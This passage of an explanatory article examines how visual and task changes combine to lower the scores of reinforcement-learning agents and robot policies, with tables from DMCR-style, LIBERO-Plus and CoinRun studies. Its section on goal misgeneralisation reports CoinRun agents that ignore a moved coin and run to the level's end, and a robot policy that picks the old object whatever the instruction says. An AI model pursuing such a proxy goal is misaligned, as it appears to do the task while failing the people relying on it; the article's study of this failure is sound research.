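Stone and colleagues make a stronger claim, that the effects of their camera, colour and background changes are "more than multiplicative". They compared the rule's prediction with the measured score for four methods, at two levels of difficulty, with fixed and with drifting changes. The prediction was too high in all 16 cases. These are the results for QT-Opt+RAD, as a share of its score of 820 without distractions:

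| Level | Changes | Predicted share | Measured share | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Fixed | 0.48 | 0.39 | 317 |
| Easy | Drifting | 0.68 | 0.42 | 343 |
| Medium | Fixed | 0.28 | 0.20 | 165 |
| Medium | Drifting | 0.39 | 0.13 | 103 |

Points scored without skill can't explain these shortfalls, because they would push the measured score above the prediction.

But this experiment tests something different from DMCR. Grigsby and Qi changed the visuals after training agents on the default look, whereas Stone and colleagues trained agents with the distractions present. The prediction therefore comes from three separately trained groups of agents, and the measured score from a fourth. The shortfall shows that learning is harder when everything varies at once, though some of it might disappear with longer training, since every agent had the same 500,000 environment steps. The experiment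 does not show how an agent trained in a plain scene would react to several simultaneous changes.

### Pairs of changes for robot arms

Success rates are easier to combine than returns, because each trial either succeeds or fails. Suppose a policy succeeds in all 100 trials in the normal scene, in 60 with a moved camera and in 70 with a new floor. Suppose also that a trial with both changes fails only if one of them would have caused a failure alone. The combined result then depends on how far the failures overlap:

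- if the floor breaks only trials that the camera also breaks, 60 succeed;
- if the two kinds of failure are unrelated, 42 succeed, as the multiplicative rule predicts;
- if no trial is broken by both, 30 succeed.

A result below 30 would mean that the two changes together broke trials that neither would have broken alone.

Fei and colleagues ran this kind of test on OpenVLA-OFT. They took six of the LIBERO-Plus factors, leaving out the wording of the instruction, and tested all 15 pairs with 2,000 trials each. The predictions below use the 97.1 per cent success rate that the policy had in unaltered scenes:

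| Pair | First alone (%) | Second alone (%) | Predicted (%) | Measured (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background, lighting | 85.8 | 82.1 | 72.5 | 67.1 |
| Background, noise | 85.8 | 71.5 | 63.1 | 51.1 |
| Background, camera | 85.8 | 57.3 | 50.6 | 37.7 |
| Lighting, camera | 82.1 | 57.3 | 48.4 | 39.7 |
| Camera, robot starting pose | 57.3 | 39.1 | 23.1 | 19.1 |

All 15 pairs fell below the multiplicative prediction, by 3 to 13 points. Fei and colleagues express this shortfall as a covariance calculated from successful trials. The success rate is s₀₀ with neither change, s₁₀ or s₀₁ with one, and s₁₁ with both. Their covariance is negative exactly when s₁₁ × s₀₀ is less than s₁₀ × s₀₁, which is the same as falling short of the multiplicative prediction. By their significance test, the shortfall is larger than chance would explain in 12 of the 15 pairs, and the three exceptions all involve lighting.

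The success rate was 85.8 per cent with only the background changed and 57.3 per cent with only the camera changed. Even if no trial failed under both changes separately, at least 43 per cent of trials should succeed under each one. Only 37.7 per cent succeeded when the two changes were combined. Some trials must therefore have failed only because of the combination, and no single-factor test could have revealed those failures.

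Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that researchers can study and address factors individually. They trained robot policies to imitate demonstrations and tested all 21 pairs of seven factors in simulation. In 16 pairs, the success rate with both changes was within 6 per cent of the success rate with the harder factor alone. Two of the other five pairs, which combined distractor objects with new object textures or new lighting, were easier than the harder factor alone.

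Their measure makes interactions hard to detect when one change is mild. If the milder change preserves 95 per cent of the success rate, the multiplicative prediction is only 5 per cent below the harder factor's score, which counts as no difference. But the choice of measure doesn't explain the disagreement, because the LIBERO-Plus pairs score 18 to 51 per cent below the harder factor on the same measure.

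A more likely reason is the difference in training scenes. Xie and colleagues trained their simulated policies in environments where the factors varied, and with 100 such environments the gap for each single factor fell below 10 points. OpenVLA-OFT was trained on its tasks in LIBERO's standard scenes. Training on varied scenes may help a policy handle two changes at once, although neither group of researchers tested this directly.

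Xie and colleagues also tested two pairs on a real robot that picked up objects from a cabinet top. Success was 91.7 per cent in the normal scene and 52.8 per cent with a new table texture. Adding a new background to the new texture gave 55.6 per cent, and adding new distractors gave 50.0 per cent. These figures are consistent with 36 trials per condition, which would make the three new-texture results 19, 20 and 18 successes. The multiplicative rule predicts 51.2 and 46.4 per cent for the two pairs. These predictions are also well within the error for so few trials, so the results can't distinguish between the two rules.

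### How many combinations a tester can afford

Seven factors give 21 pairs, 35 groups of three, and 120 combinations of two or more in total. Testing combinations doesn't require new training, since the same trained agent can be tested in every scene. With DMCR's 300 episodes per test, testing all 21 pairs takes 6,300 episodes for each agent, which is feasible in simulation.

Testing is slower on a physical robot. With 36 trials per pair, testing all 21 pairs takes 756 trials, or about 25 hours at two minutes per trial, and would still miss most interactions. Detecting the difference between success rates of 52.8 and 46.4 per cent, with the usual 80 per cent chance of detection, takes about 480 trials per pair, or roughly 10,000 for all 21 pairs.

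A plan that needs fewer tests is to change all the factors together, then restore one at a time to its training value. For seven factors, this takes eight tests. If restoring the camera recovers most of the score, the camera matters in the combined scene, regardless of the effect of changing it alone. The plan doesn't identify every pair of factors that interact, so a tester would still want to test the pairs that will often occur together, such as a low sun and long shadows on a new floor.

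### The coin at the end of the level

Even a test of all 120 combinations would keep the task the same. An agent could pass every one and still fail when a wall moves, the floor becomes slippery or the goal changes. The best-known demonstration of this kind of failure uses CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, whose levels vary in both layout and appearance.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play CoinRun from its images. The character starts at the left of the level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. In the test, Langosco and colleagues put it at a random accessible place. The agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles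 competently.

They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills but pursues something other than what the reward was for. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or dies. In training, "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward, so the reward did not favour the first rule over the second.

A visual test has the same blind spot. Compare an agent that seeks the coin with one that simply runs right, and assume both can find their way past obstacles in any scenery:

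| Test | Agent that seeks the coin | Agent that runs right |
|---|---|---|
| New background | Gets the coin | Gets the coin |
| Slightly moved camera | Gets the coin | Gets the coin |
| Coin in a new colour | May miss the coin | Gets the coin |
| Coin in a new place | Gets the coin | Gets it only by accident |

If the coin changed colour, the agent that learned the wrong goal would keep its full score, and a tester might mistakenly conclude that it recognises coins of any colour. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, studied CoinRun agents trained with the same algorithm, PPO. Their results suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. If so, no change to the coin's appearance would affect the agent.

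Only one visual change, erasing the coin from the image, might have raised suspicion. Langosco and colleagues ran a similar test on the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward. They compared its estimates for 950 images with and without a visible coin, and the coin made no discernible difference. But seeing an agent finish its usual levels without a visible coin wouldn't tell a tester what it would do if the coin were elsewhere. An agent that had learned to seek the coin might also run right when none was visible, because the coin had always been on the right.

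Changes to the environment itself were more informative. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall. This rules out the explanation that the agent had learned to head for the wall. The critic's value estimates were highest just before the wall, so the agent's policy and critic had learned different substitutes for the coin.

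The success rate in the moved-coin test needs a baseline because the character often bumps into the coin on its way. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The paper suggests that the small difference may come from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the standard agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

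Varying the coin's position in training largely fixed the problem. Langosco and colleagues found a great improvement when just 2 per cent of training levels had a randomly placed coin, and more variation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result: agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20 per cent of the level later collected coins anywhere. But a little variation isn't always enough. In a maze game where the reward was cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues' agents kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large region.

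Some mistaken goals depend on appearance. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then offered them a red line and a yellow gem. The agents chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Changing only the line's colour would have been a purely visual test and might well have exposed the agents' reliance on colour. The CoinRun agent relied on a direction instead, which repainting does not change.

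### A new goal in the same scene

An agent can also fail when nothing in the scene changes. Fei and colleagues left the objects on the table as they were and changed only the target object and the written instruction. Success dropped almost to zero. For example, when the robot was told to pick up the butter, it still picked up the alphabet soup, the target in the original task.

The drop was especially severe for OpenVLA-OFT, which had succeeded in 97.6 per cent of the same group of tasks with new backgrounds. When Fei and colleagues gave it no instruction in those tasks, its success rate barely changed. It had apparently learned to use the look of the scene to decide which object to pick up. Its high background score still measures how well it copes with new wallpaper and table tops, but it isn't evidence that the robot understands its task.

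Changes in physics can go unnoticed in the same way. In the two-pixel example, the agent that read only the plain pixel overshot once its motors became stronger.

### Isolation as a design choice

Researchers who build visual tests deliberately keep the task fixed. Grigsby and Qi contrast DMCR, which tests only perception, with Procgen, which requires a more universal kind of generalisation. Cherepanov and colleagues defend KAGE-Bench on similar grounds, because if the score drops after a single change, the developer knows what to work on.

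The CoinRun experiment supports this argument, because Langosco and colleagues found the problem by moving one object and keeping the rest of the game the same. The object's position is a factor outside the renderer, but changing one thing at a time still exposed the agent's failure. Visual tests can therefore be one part of a larger set that also varies object positions, physics and goals.

Single-factor tests miss interactions between factors, no matter how many tests are run. For OpenVLA-OFT, a developer who multiplied the background and camera results would have overestimated by 13 points how often the model succeeds when both change. Broader tests have to include combinations, and when one fails, the developer has to go back to narrower tests to find out why.

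Cherepanov and colleagues acknowledge that KAGE-Bench is narrow. It uses a single two-dimensional game, its visual changes are stylised rather than photorealistic, and its order of difficulty may hold only for this benchmark and this family of agents. The game's settings also allow new mechanics such as double jumps, but the researchers advise treating any such addition as a separate benchmark, because it would introduce factors that interact with the visual change.

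KAGE-Bench leaves changes of geometry and perspective to future work, so it does not test the effect of moving the camera. In LIBERO-Plus, moving the camera lowered the success of robot policies more than any other visual change.
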